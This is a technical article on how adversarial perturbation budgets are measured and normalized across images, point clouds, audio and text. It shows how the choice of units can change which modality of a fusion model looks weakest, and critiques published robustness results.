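# Making perturbation budgets comparable across images, point clouds, audio and text

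## What a perturbation budget measures in images, point clouds, audio and text

A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make to an input in a test of adversarial robustness. The attacker is looking for an adversarial example, an input that is very close to an ordinary one but that the model gets wrong. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph of a cat as a dog after changes too small to see. The test's designer sets the budget to define what counts as "very close". This causes little trouble when all the inputs are of one kind. But many models now take several modalities, or kinds of input, at once, such as camera images with lidar scans or video with its soundtrack. The designer then has one budget in pixel values and another in metres or in sample values, with no conversion between them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards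 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remarked that each domain needs its own distance metric, and considered only images.

### Norms, attacks and scores

A model receives an input as a list of numbers, x, and the attacker adds a second list, the perturbation δ. An L-p norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The L0 norm counts the entries that change, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. If the four pixels of a grey image, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, the L0 size of the change is 3, the L2 size is √0.03, or about 0.17, and the L-infinity size is 0.1. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner's L0 counts pixels instead of entries, so a pixel counts once whether one or all of its three colour values change.

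The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference point for the field. It needs the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Each step computes

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ loss) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget. With ε = 0.1, a pixel that started at 0.50 and that a step would carry to 0.63 ends at 0.60. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheaper relative that takes one step of size ε and stops. Adversarial training uses such attacks for defense: at every round of training the cat photograph gives way to the altered version that the current model finds hardest, still labelled "cat". Formally, the training minimizes the average over the data of the worst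 loss that any allowed δ can cause. The budget therefore enters twice, once when a defender trains the model and once when somebody tests it.

The usual score is robust accuracy. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 620 are still correct after the strongest attack tried within the budget, its robust accuracy is 62%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, defines robust accuracy strictly as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It notes that computing this exactly is NP-hard for L-p budgets, even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower. A certificate, a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction, gives a lower bound. Relying on attacks complicates comparisons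 across modalities, because the attacks on one modality may be much closer to the true worst case than the attacks on another, and a modality with weak attacks will look robust.

A fusion model combines several modalities into one prediction. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies a detector that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image and a lidar scan. The early-fusion version adds the lidar depths to the image as extra channels beside red, green and blue. The late-fusion version processes the two inputs in separate networks and joins the results in a shared final stage.

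### The usual units

For images, the budget nearly always bounds pixel values. A stored pixel has 256 brightness levels per colour, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Croce and colleagues fixed budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs, and 4/255 in L-infinity for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They took these thresholds from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same under any allowed change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses benchmark tracks defined by the same budgets. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in those tracks reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% robust accuracy. Researchers treat pixel values as continuous, and the attacker cannot add or remove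 any because the image size is fixed.

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three dimensions, typically from a lidar or a depth camera. The budget limits how far the points can move, measured in metres for street scenes and as a fraction of the object's size for single objects, which researchers first rescale. For street scenes, Wang and colleagues trained their detector against lidar shifts of up to 0.3 m and camera changes of up to 2 levels of pixel intensity, and used different Greek letters for the two bounds to stress that they are not directly comparable. For single objects, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, fit 1,024 points into a unit cube and allow an L-infinity change of 0.16, about five times 8/255; *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) uses budgets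 of 0.18 and 0.45. Since an L-infinity bound applies to each coordinate separately, a point can move √3 times as far along a diagonal as along an axis.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) sorts the known attacks into those that add points, those that delete them and those that move them. An L-p norm needs an entry-by-entry difference, which no longer exists once the number of points changes, so Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, used distances between sets. These start from the gap between each point of the altered cloud and the nearest original point. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps and the Chamfer distance is their average. Xiang and colleagues square each gap, but *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) does not, so on a cloud measured in metres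 the first Chamfer budget is in square metres and the second in metres. The 2023 paper allows a Chamfer distance of 30 cm. Because this is an average, an attack that moves only a tenth of the points could leave each of them 3 m from its nearest original. In the paper's experiments, few points moved, but they moved by large distances.

In audio, the entries are the samples of a waveform, commonly 16,000 per second. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, store each sample as a signed 16-bit number, from about −32,768 to 32,768, while other work rescales the waveform to run from −1 to 1. An image budget does not transfer well to audio. On the 16-bit scale, 8/255 of the maximum amplitude is about 1,028, roughly twice the L-infinity change of 500 that *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defenses for speech recognition, describes as fairly perceptible. *WaveGuard* also lists earlier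 attacks that stayed within 400 or 100.

Audio researchers also often state the change in decibels relative to the recording. Carlini and Wagner made a speech recognizer transcribe sentences of their choosing with perturbations that averaged −31 dB. By their definition, this means that the peak of the perturbation was about 3% of the peak of the signal. They compare the difference to that between a quiet room and a person talking. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) instead sets its budget as a signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂), which compares energy over the whole utterance. A short click has a high peak and little energy, so these two measures cannot be converted into each other either.

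An audio budget also depends on where the perturbation is applied. *SmoothGuard* (2025), a defense that adds random noise to a model's inputs, can add it to the waveform or to the spectrogram, the map of energy by time and frequency that many audio models compute first. A bound on one is not a bound on the other. An attacker can also lengthen the recording. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) places a short segment before the speech and caps the segment's amplitude at ε. Because the speech itself is unchanged, ε limits the loudness of the added segment rather than the amount of change to the original.

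Text is discrete, so it can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, and its budget is a number of edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) defines an edit as deleting, inserting or substituting one token, which is a word or a piece of one. The attacker may split text into tokens differently from the model. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts single characters, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) also reports attacks on whole phrases. "At most three edits" can therefore mean three characters or three words. The meaning of a budget also depends on which edits are allowed. *AdaptDel* (2025) notes that if the attacker may delete but not insert, the distance from one text to another differs from the distance back.

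Norm bounds can be applied to text, but they are not much use there. If each character is represented as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, replacing a character changes two entries by 1 each, which is an L-infinity change of 1. A bound of 8/255 therefore forbids every edit, and a bound of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole text. Counting edits is also flawed, because one substitution can reverse the meaning of a sentence and with it the true label. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework, therefore treats an attack as a combinatorial search under constraints such as a grammar check or a limit on how far a replacement word may be from the original in meaning. Depending on these constraints, two attackers allowed the same number of edits may have very different freedom.

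*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) allows changes to 10% of the tokens in text and an L-infinity change of 0.01 in audio. It finds audio attacks about as effective as image attacks and attributes this to sound being continuous, whereas text is tightly constrained. That explanation may well be right, but the two budgets are not known to be equally permissive, and a different pair might have made the contrast between audio and text smaller or larger.

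### The same ε in inputs of different length

Even if the units agreed and 8/255 were a sensible L-infinity budget for images, point clouds and audio, the budgets would still differ in L2, because the largest L2 change within an L-infinity budget of ε depends on the number of entries, n. That change is ε√n, reached by moving every entry by the full ε. The table gives this figure, along with the change per entry when an L2 budget of 0.5 is spread evenly over all the entries.

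| Input | Entries (n) | Largest L2 change at ε = 8/255 | Change per entry at L2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.0090 |
| 1,024 points in three dimensions | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.0090 |
| 1 second of audio at 16 kHz | 16,000 | 4.0 | 0.0040 |
| Image, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.0013 |
| 10 seconds of audio at 16 kHz | 160,000 | 12.5 | 0.00125 |

The larger image allows seven times the L2 change of the point cloud at the same ε, and ten seconds of sound allow about three times as much as one second. Under a fixed L2 budget, by contrast, entries can change more in shorter inputs. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) gives the growth of L2 distance with dimension as a reason to prefer L-infinity for images of varying resolution. It also suggests dividing the L2 distance by n, but this overcorrects. A uniform change of ε becomes ε/√n, so longer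 inputs appear to have changed less. Dividing by √n instead gives ε.

An attack may also use less than its full budget. Chen and colleagues report a mean L2 change of 0.16 for their best attack on PointNet, a standard point-cloud classifier, although their L-infinity budget would permit an L2 change of 8.9. Budgets in different norms are hard to compare even within a single modality. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel finds a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% over 98 models at 8/255 in L-infinity and 76.36% over 20 models at 0.5 in L2. The two groups contain different models, so the gap does not exactly measure the difference between the budgets, but Bunzel also considers the L2 budget the weaker threat.

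### Who spends the budget

With a fusion model, one must also specify which inputs the attacker can change. A single-modality attacker changes only one. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the audio waveform within an L-infinity bound and left the video and the question unchanged. Their strongest attack caused one audio-video model to get wrong 96% of the multiple-choice questions it had previously answered correctly.

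A full-budget attacker has a separate perturbation budget for each modality and may use all of them in full. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, write the budgets as εₐ for audio and εᵥ for vision, and treat a single-modality attack as the case where one of them is zero. Their model recognizes musical instruments from a video frame and its sound, with 88.46% accuracy on clean inputs. A one-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy to 50.00% when it changed only the sound, 25.00% when it changed only the frame, and 15.38% when it changed both.

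*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a budget among modalities. It bounds the change in modality m by wₘ·εₘ and requires the weights wₘ to sum to 1, so a larger share for one modality leaves less for the others. It applies these bounds to the features that a model computes from its inputs, not to the raw inputs. An attacker who can choose the weights is at least as strong as a single-modality attacker, because all the weight can go to one modality, but is never stronger than a full-budget attacker with the same εₘ. True robust accuracy is therefore lowest against the full-budget attacker. If the weights are fixed in advance, say at one half each, a single-modality attack at full strength may do more harm than a divided one. Bounds on all the changes together can also limit joint attacks.

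Dividing a budget requires an exchange rate, the amount of change in one modality that counts as equal to one unit of change in another. If an attacker could trade between the two training budgets of Wang and colleagues, giving up one level of pixel intensity would allow another 0.15 m of lidar displacement. This rate follows from the sizes of the two budgets, and nobody has argued that the two changes are equivalent. The single-modality results of Tian and Xu also depend on an exchange rate, though less visibly. Vision looks like the weaker modality in their model, at 25% against 50%, but only if εᵥ and εₐ are equal in some relevant sense, and rescaling one of them can reverse such a ranking.

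A normalization is a rule that puts budgets in different units on a common scale, so that equal numbers count as equal budgets. What should count as equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer deciding which sensor to protect first would want equal budgets to allow changes that require the same effort from an attacker. Someone worried about attacks that people fail to see or hear would want the changes to be equally hard to notice. A researcher ranking defenses may only need budgets that degrade an undefended model's performance equally. These purposes can require different conversion rates between the same two modalities.

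## Why a change of units can change which modality looks weakest

One way to find the weakest modality of a fusion model is to measure how far an attacker must move each input to flip the prediction, and pick the modality with the smallest distance. But the numerical value of a distance depends on its unit, so changing one modality's units can change which modality looks weakest. A linear model is simple enough to show this exactly.

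### The smallest change that flips a linear model

Take a model that adds a weighted sum of image values x₁ to a weighted sum of audio values x₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b.

It answers "yes" if f is positive and "no" if f is negative. For an input with f = M > 0, the number M is the decision margin, the amount by which f must fall before the answer flips. An attacker who changes only modality m, by δ, changes f by w_m·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖w_m‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ in size, and the attacker reaches that limit by pointing δ exactly against w_m. The smallest L2 change that flips the answer, or radius, is therefore

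r_m = M / ‖w_m‖₂.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the average size, over the data, of the smallest change to an input that changes its predicted class. In the paper's running example, each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels classifies every image correctly, but its robustness is only a√d for images of d pixels, so it is very fragile when a is small.

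Let M = 1, with weight norms of 2 for the image and 5 for the audio. The radii are 0.5 and 0.2, so audio looks weakest. Suppose an engineer then stores the audio values ten times larger and divides the audio weights by ten, so that the model's output for every recording stays the same. The audio weight norm falls to 0.5 and the audio radius rises to 2, so the image now looks weakest, even though the same sound still fools the model. In general, multiplying a modality's values by s and dividing its weights by s multiplies its radius by s, and in this example the ranking flips at s = 2.5. The same is true for L-infinity budgets, where the radius is M divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so the radius also grows in proportion to s.

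Ordinary file formats differ by much more than a factor of ten. If the first pair of radii refers to pixels from 0 to 1 and a waveform from −1 to 1, the usual alternatives give these results:

| Image values | Audio values | Image radius | Audio radius | Looks weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | audio |
| 0 to 255 | −1 to 1 | 127.5 | 0.2 | audio |
| 0 to 1 | 16-bit integers | 0.5 | 6,554 | image |
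| 0 to 255 | 16-bit integers | 127.5 | 6,554 | image |

Robust accuracy at a fixed ε has the same weakness. With the formats in the first row and ε = 0.3 for both modalities, the audio attack succeeds and the image attack fails. With 16-bit audio and ε = 1 for both, the results reverse. Converting the audio budget along with the audio values, from 0.3 to about 9,830, would have left the results unchanged. The reversal occurs because using the same ε for both modalities treats one image unit as equal to one audio unit, whatever those units are.

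The ranking of defenses can reverse too. If a joint budget limits the L2 norm of both changes combined, the smallest change that flips the answer has size M / √(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²). Suppose M is 1 for two models, and their weight norms are 2 for the first modality and 5 for audio in model A, and 4 and 3 in model B. Their joint radii are 0.19 and 0.20, so B looks slightly more robust. If the audio values are made ten times larger by a change of units, the radii become 0.49 and 0.25, and A looks almost twice as robust as B. Rescaling could not reverse the order if one model had the smaller norm in both modalities.

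### Noise in one source at a time

Units can also affect what a model learns. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analysed a linear model under random noise. Each of its two sources carries its own information, z₁ or z₂, and both carry the shared information z₃. The quantity to predict is β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂ + β₃·z₃. The model can take z₃ from either source, with weights g₁ and g₂, and makes no error on clean data as long as g₁ + g₂ = β₃. Adding noise of variance σ² to every value of source 1 gives an expected squared error of σ²(‖β₁‖² + ‖g₁‖²), and adding it to source 2 instead gives σ²(‖β₂‖² + ‖g₂‖²). Kim and Ghosh choose g₁ and g₂ to make the larger of these two errors as small as possible. With β₁ = β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 2, for example, the best choice is g₁ = g₂ = 1.

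This analysis assumes the same noise variance in both sources. If an engineer stores the values of source 2 at half their size and doubles the weights to compensate, while the noise keeps its variance σ², then the noise in source 2 is twice as large in the old units, and its error is 4σ²(1 + g₂²). The best choice moves to g₁ ≈ 1.78 and g₂ ≈ 0.22. The change in storage format alone would cause training for balanced robustness to make the model take nearly all the shared information from source 1.

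In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh replace the noise with an FGSM attack that changes every value by ε. They conclude that if the sources' own contributions are well enough balanced, training against attacks on both sources at once protects against single-source attacks equally well. In their example, an attack on source m lowers the model's score by ε(1 + g_m), where g_m is the shared weight placed on source m and the two weights sum to 2. A joint attack lowers the score by 4ε however the shared weight is divided, so every division is equally good under joint training, which may not find the even one. The result also depends on using the same ε for both sources. If the budget for source 2 is 1.5ε, joint training moves all the shared weight to source 1, and an attack on source 1 alone then lowers the score by 3ε. Dividing the weight 1.4 to 0.6 would have limited the drop from either single-source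 attack to 2.4ε.

The same paper's experiments use a detector that finds cars from camera images and lidar scans, with noise levels set by hand. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.75τ, where τ is 255 for pixel values and 0.2 for lidar coordinates, which are in metres. A pixel's full range is 255, but 0.2 m is far less than the range of a lidar. This choice equates 191 levels of pixel intensity with 0.15 m, or one level with 0.8 mm. Wang and colleagues' training budgets for the same two kinds of sensor imply 15 cm per level, about 190 times as much. Kim and Ghosh do not offer their numbers as a conversion, and they say that equal noise levels for pixels and points are hard to set.

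They add, correctly, that their aim of balancing the damage from faults in different sources does not depend on the noise levels, but the measured balance does. With noise in one source at a time, the undefended detector's average precision (a standard detection score) on easy cars was 47.41% when the worse source was noisy, 26.70 points lower than when the other was. Training against single-source noise raised the lower score to 71.65% and cut the gap to 3.71 points. Weaker noise in the worse source would presumably have narrowed the original gap without any training. A second corruption in the paper avoids the problem of units by keeping only 16 of the lidar's 64 lasers and one in four rows of the image.

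### A bound for deep fusion models

The weights of a deep network do not give its radius directly, but a similar formula gives a lower bound. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, consider models in which a separate network, the encoder, turns each modality into features, and a linear classifier combines the features into a score for each class. They write the lead of the true class y over a competing class j as

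h_y − h_j = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β.

Here ζ_m is the unimodal margin, the distance from the features of modality m to the boundary between the two classes in that modality's part of the classifier. The integration factor c_m is the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights for modality m, and it determines how strongly a change in ζ_m affects the decision. The constant β is the difference between the two classes' bias terms. The Lipschitz constant τ_m is the most that ζ_m can change per unit of L2 change in input m.

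To reach the boundary, an attacker has to remove the whole lead. A change δ_m in modality m can reduce the lead by at most c_mτ_m‖δ_m‖₂. Adding the reductions from both modalities and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives their Theorem 3.3, a lower bound on the L2 norm of any joint change that succeeds:

‖δ‖₂ ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²).

For a single-modality attack, only one term remains in the denominator, and Proposition 3.4 gives

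‖δ_m‖₂ ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c_mτ_m).

Yang and colleagues call the product η_m = c_mτ_m the vulnerability indicator of modality m. In the linear model above, η_m is ‖w_m‖₂ and both bounds are exact. In a deep network the bounds may be loose, because the encoder can be much less steep near a given input than τ_m allows. A smaller bound for audio than for video therefore does not prove that audio is easier to attack.

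The bounds suggest why attacks on a model's preferred modality tend to succeed. When one modality is sufficient during training, the model learns little from the others, so their margins stay small. This lowers the numerator, which is the same for every attack, so the model becomes weaker against all of them. The preferred modality also gets a larger c, which raises its η and makes attacks on it more effective. A model prefers a modality because it separates the classes well on clean data, and such a modality can still have a large τ. If η₁ is then much larger than η₂, the joint bound is nearly the same as the bound for attacking modality 1 alone, and an attacker gains little by also perturbing the other input. In the linear example, the joint radius is 0.19 and the audio radius is 0.20. Yang and colleagues report this pattern on Kinetics-Sounds, an audio-video dataset on which the model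 prefers audio and is most vulnerable to attacks on it.

However, τ_m is a change in margin divided by a change in input, so its value depends on the input's units. If we multiply the values of modality m by s and adjust the encoder to produce the same features, τ_m falls by a factor of s, while the classifier and c_m do not change. So η_m also falls by a factor of s, and the single-modality bound rises by the same factor, as in the linear model.

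Two later papers use bounds of the same form. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGG*, a method that discards training samples with a corrupted modality, estimated the Lipschitz constants of audio and visual encoders on Kinetics-Sounds. The audio encoder had the larger constant in every comparison, with 8.74 against 6.31 after ordinary training, 6.52 against 5.18 after an earlier balancing method and 4.83 against 4.26 after SAGG. Storing the audio values 1.4 times as large would reverse the order in all three cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also give a radius for equal L2 changes in every modality, but which changes count as equal again depends on the units.

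Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, carry the bound over to late fusion, where each modality has its own classifier and the model averages their scores with weights v₁ and v₂. If ξ_m is the lead of the true class in classifier m, and τ_m now limits how fast ξ_m can change, the joint bound is

(v₁ξ₁ + v₂ξ₂) / √((v₁τ₁)² + (v₂τ₂)²).

They use this bound to argue for enlarging the leads ξ_m, which do not depend on the input's units. Using it to choose the weights would be riskier, because the best weights do depend on those units. For a single input, the bound is largest when v_m is proportional to ξ_m/τ_m². If audio and another modality had equal ξ and τ, each would get a weight of one half, but changing the audio units so that its values were ten times larger would raise its best weight to 100/101. The training method of Yang and colleagues includes a similar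 step, which freezes the encoders and adjusts the weight of each modality to raise a joint L2 bound, so the resulting model can depend on the input's units.

### What a change of units leaves intact

Whether a model relies on a modality does not depend on units. The direct test is to remove the modality and see how far accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues did this on Food101, a dataset of paired images and text, where their ordinarily trained model was 82.18% accurate. Accuracy fell to 78.31% without the image and to 4.97% without the text. The test works even for text, which they did not attack with gradients because it is discrete. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues remove a modality by setting its values to zero. Rescaling the values does not change what zero represents, but shifting them does. Zero is black when pixels run from 0 to 1 and mid-grey when they run from −1 to 1. Substituting the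 average input avoids this problem.

The integration factor c can misrepresent how much a model relies on a modality. If an encoder's features double and the classifier's weights for them halve, c halves and τ doubles, although the model computes the same function. The product of c and τ, η, stays the same under such internal rescaling and is rescaled only by a change in the input's units.

Comparisons within one modality also hold in any units. For example, SAGG lowered the Lipschitz constant of the audio encoder by 45% relative to ordinary training, and rescaling the audio would not change that percentage. A ratio between modalities is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues use η for vision divided by η for audio to show that their training reduces the imbalance between the two. Suppose that training moves this ratio from 0.2 to 0.6, closer to 1. If the audio were rescaled so that its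 values were ten times larger, the same two models would have ratios of 2 and 6, and the training would seem to have made the imbalance worse. The ratio triples in any units, but whether it moves closer to 1 depends on the units. The claim that one modality is the weakest also depends on them, since it compares two radii and needs an exchange rate.

### Which normalizations survive which changes

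Normalizing the change δ by dividing it by a quantity in the same units can remove the dependence on units. The choice of divisor determines which changes of format leave the result unchanged. Formats can differ in scale, such as pixel values from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, and in origin, such as lidar coordinates measured from the sensor or from the centre of an object.

The raw norm of a perturbation δ changes whenever the inputs are rescaled. Shifting the origin doesn't affect it, because δ is the difference between two inputs. Dividing by the norm of the clean input cancels the scale but makes the result depend on the origin. For example, a uniformly mid-grey image has a positive norm when pixels run from 0 to 1 and a norm of zero when they run from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues, who attack features, measure vulnerability as the gradient norm times the feature norm, which stays the same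 under a change of scale. However, their training penalty uses only the gradient norm, so it still depends on the units.

The standard deviation of a modality's values over a dataset doesn't depend on the origin and grows in proportion to the scale, so dividing a perturbation budget by it removes the effect of both. The width of the allowed range has the same properties, and *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for robustness tests, divides by that. This requires a known range, which pixels have but coordinates in metres usually don't. The distance between the average inputs of two classes would also work. Fawzi and colleagues show that this distance limits how robust any linear classifier can be, and in their example with the lines the radius is exactly half of it, whatever the scale of the pixels.

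Units can also differ within a modality, for example when a table lists both age and income. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, point out that Euclidean distance assumes equally scaled and uncorrelated features. One of their remedies is the Mahalanobis distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where δ is the perturbation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Rescaling a feature changes δ and Σ together, so the distance stays the same. They also try weights based on how strongly each feature correlates with the label, but correlations have no units, so these weights cannot cancel the units of δ.

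| Size of δ measured by | Survives a change of scale | Survives a shift of origin | Survives a different scale for each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw norm | no | yes | no |
| Norm divided by the input's norm | yes | no | no |
| Norm divided by the allowed range | yes | yes | only with a range for each entry |
| Norm divided by the standard deviation | yes | yes | only with a standard deviation for each entry |
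| Norm divided by the distance between class averages | yes | yes | no |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | yes | yes |
| Norm weighted by correlation with the label | no | yes | no |

Two normalizations that are unaffected by the same changes of units can still rank the modalities differently. The original radii were 0.5 for the image and 0.2 for the audio. Dividing them by the allowed ranges, 1 and 2, gives 0.5 and 0.1, so audio looks weakest. Now suppose the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the audio samples, from a quiet recording, have one of 0.05. Dividing the radii by these standard deviations gives 2 and 4, so the image looks weakest. Both rankings hold in any units, and the choice between them depends on whether the size of a perturbation should be judged relative to the range the format allows or to how much the data usually vary.

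## Using one number for every modality, or picking one by hand for each

Most researchers who attack several modalities do not normalize their budgets. Some use a single ε, usually one that is standard for images, for every kind of input. Others pick a separate number for each modality by judgement. Either way, they are deciding which perturbation sizes count as equal across modalities, and their conclusions about which modality is weakest depend on that decision.

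### The image budget in six modalities

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, attacked three models, UniBind, ImageBind and LanguageBind. Each of these has one encoder per modality, and all the encoders map their inputs into one shared space. Every class has a fixed centre in that space, and the model answers with the class whose centre lies closest in angle to the input's embedding, the vector that the encoder produces. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard set of four, with L-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 in every modality. UniBind, which accepts the most kinds of input, gave these results at the smallest budget:

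| Input | Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 2/255 (%) | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | ImageNet | 82.9 | 4.0 | 95% |
| Photographs | Places365 | 38.6 | 0.6 | 98% |
| Video | MSR-VTT | 34.7 | 17.0 | 51% |
| Video | UCF-101 | 74.3 | 20.3 | 73% |
| Event camera (records changes in brightness) | N-ImageNet | 12.7 | 6.2 | 51% |
| Point clouds | ModelNet40 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 100% |
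| Thermal images | LLVIP | 72.9 | 8.9 | 88% |
| Audio | ESC-50 | 70.6 | 7.7 | 89% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs such as audio and point clouds are "especially vulnerable". The table supports this for point clouds but not for audio, which lost a smaller share of its accuracy than either set of photographs. Audio also lost less than ImageNet in the other two models, with losses of 88% and 96% for ImageBind and 88% and 91% for LanguageBind. The paper also gives UniBind's loss on thermal images as 78.13%, but that figure matches ImageBind's accuracies, and UniBind's own accuracies give a loss of 88%.

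The share of accuracy lost is a rough measure, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ESC-50 has 50, so an attacker has about twenty times as many wrong answers to aim for with a photograph as with a sound. LLVIP's thermal images have only two classes, which leaves one wrong answer, so Liao and colleagues dropped two of the four attacks on them. The thermal scores therefore also come from a weaker test.

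Video is the most resistant modality in UniBind and the least resistant in LanguageBind, where accuracy at 2/255 fell from 43.6% to 0.6% on MSR-VTT and from 71.5% to 0.4% on UCF-101. The data and the nominal budget are the same, so the difference must come from the encoders, the way they scale their inputs, or how well the attacks worked on them. There is some reason to suspect the attacks, because UniBind's accuracy on MSR-VTT fell by 17.7 points at 2/255 but by only another 3.3 points when the budget grew fourfold. An attack that stalls, for example because the model's gradients have become uninformative, can produce this kind of plateau. If that happened here, the 13.7% accuracy that remained at 8/255 overstates the video encoder's robustness.

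### What 2/255 allows

Liao and colleagues do not say which units ε is in for any of the six modalities. Here is what an L-infinity budget of 2/255, or 0.0078, would allow in some common formats:

| Input values | Largest change at ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | 2 brightness levels |
| Pixels divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | half a brightness level |
| Point coordinates in a cube of side 1 | 0.8% of the side |
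| Waveform from −1 to 1 | 257 on the 16-bit scale |
| Natural logarithm of the energy in each frequency band | 0.03 dB |

The last two rows are both plausible formats for sound. On a waveform, 257 falls between the limits of 100 and 400 used by the earlier speech attacks that *WaveGuard* lists. On a log spectrogram, the same ε allows only changes in loudness that are far too small to hear. A result of 7.7% would therefore be fairly ordinary for a waveform but alarming for a log spectrogram.

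The point-cloud result raises a similar doubt. Attacks on single objects usually have much larger budgets. Chen and colleagues, for example, allowed each coordinate to move by 0.16 in a unit cube, about twenty times 2/255. UniBind's point encoder may be so fragile that a shift of 0.8% defeats it on every object, but the result could also come from clipping. Attacks written for images commonly clip each altered value to the range from 0 to 1, because a pixel outside that range is not valid. Point clouds are often centred on the origin, so about half of their coordinates are negative, and clipping would set all of these to zero. A coordinate of −0.6 would move by 0.6, about 77 times the budget, and only points with three positive coordinates, about one in eight, would stay in place.

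The paper does not say whether the attacks clipped their inputs, and it does not link to any code. Running the whole procedure with ε = 0 would show whether clipping is the cause. If accuracy on point clouds stayed at 71.8%, it would not be. The same control would be useful for audio, since waveforms and standardized spectrograms also contain negative values.

Even if the encoders are as fragile as they look, a score of 0.0% at the smallest budget shows only that the smallest change that fools the model is below 2/255 for every test object. That change could be slightly below 2/255 or a hundred times smaller.

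### Robust accuracy that rises with the budget

Liao and colleagues also propose a defense for UniBind. They leave its encoders unchanged and add a small network, the head, between each encoder and the class centres. The head first learns to reproduce the encoder's embeddings of clean inputs. It then trains on attacked inputs, which the researchers generated in advance with one of the four attacks at 8/255. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the defended model reached these accuracies:

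| Dataset | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 63.8 | 9.3 | 5.85 | 4.7 |
| ModelNet40 (point clouds) | 31.0 | 53.4 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| LLVIP (thermal images) | 74.5 | 93.0 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| ESC-50 (audio) | 40.1 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 48.3 |

The last three rows cannot be true robust accuracies. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make every change that is possible at 2/255, so robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The attacker can also leave the input unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Based on the table, the true values at 8/255 are therefore at most 31.0% for point clouds, 74.5% for thermal images and 35.4% for audio, and they could be far lower.

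The most likely explanation is that the test attacks targeted the original model, not the defended one. Liao and colleagues do not say whether they generated new attacks for the test. Their formula for the cross-entropy loss uses the worst attack on the current head, but in the experiments they describe making the attacks in advance, so the head was never trained on attacks designed against it.

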